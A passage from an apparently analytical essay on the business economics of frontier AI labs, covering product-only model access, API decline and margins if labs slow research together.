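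A less drastic option is for a lab to keep training but offer its best models only inside its own products, where rivals would find it harder to undercut them. Narayanan and Kapur mention a prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that frontier labs will let their API businesses decline in order to protect products with higher margins. Customers with the most demanding work would pay a large premium for the best models, and everyone else would use open models. The lab would save nothing on research, so it would need enough premium customers to pay for it.

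The calculation changes if all the labs slow down together, as they might if bigger training runs stopped producing much better models. They would no longer need to spend 35% of revenue on research computing, and their older models would keep their value for longer. Prices would probably fall towards the $50 that covers serving and running costs. At that price, a lab with a 30% premium would charge $65 and make $15, a 23% margin, which is higher than Accenture's. Anthropic would still have to pay for the machines it had reserved for research.
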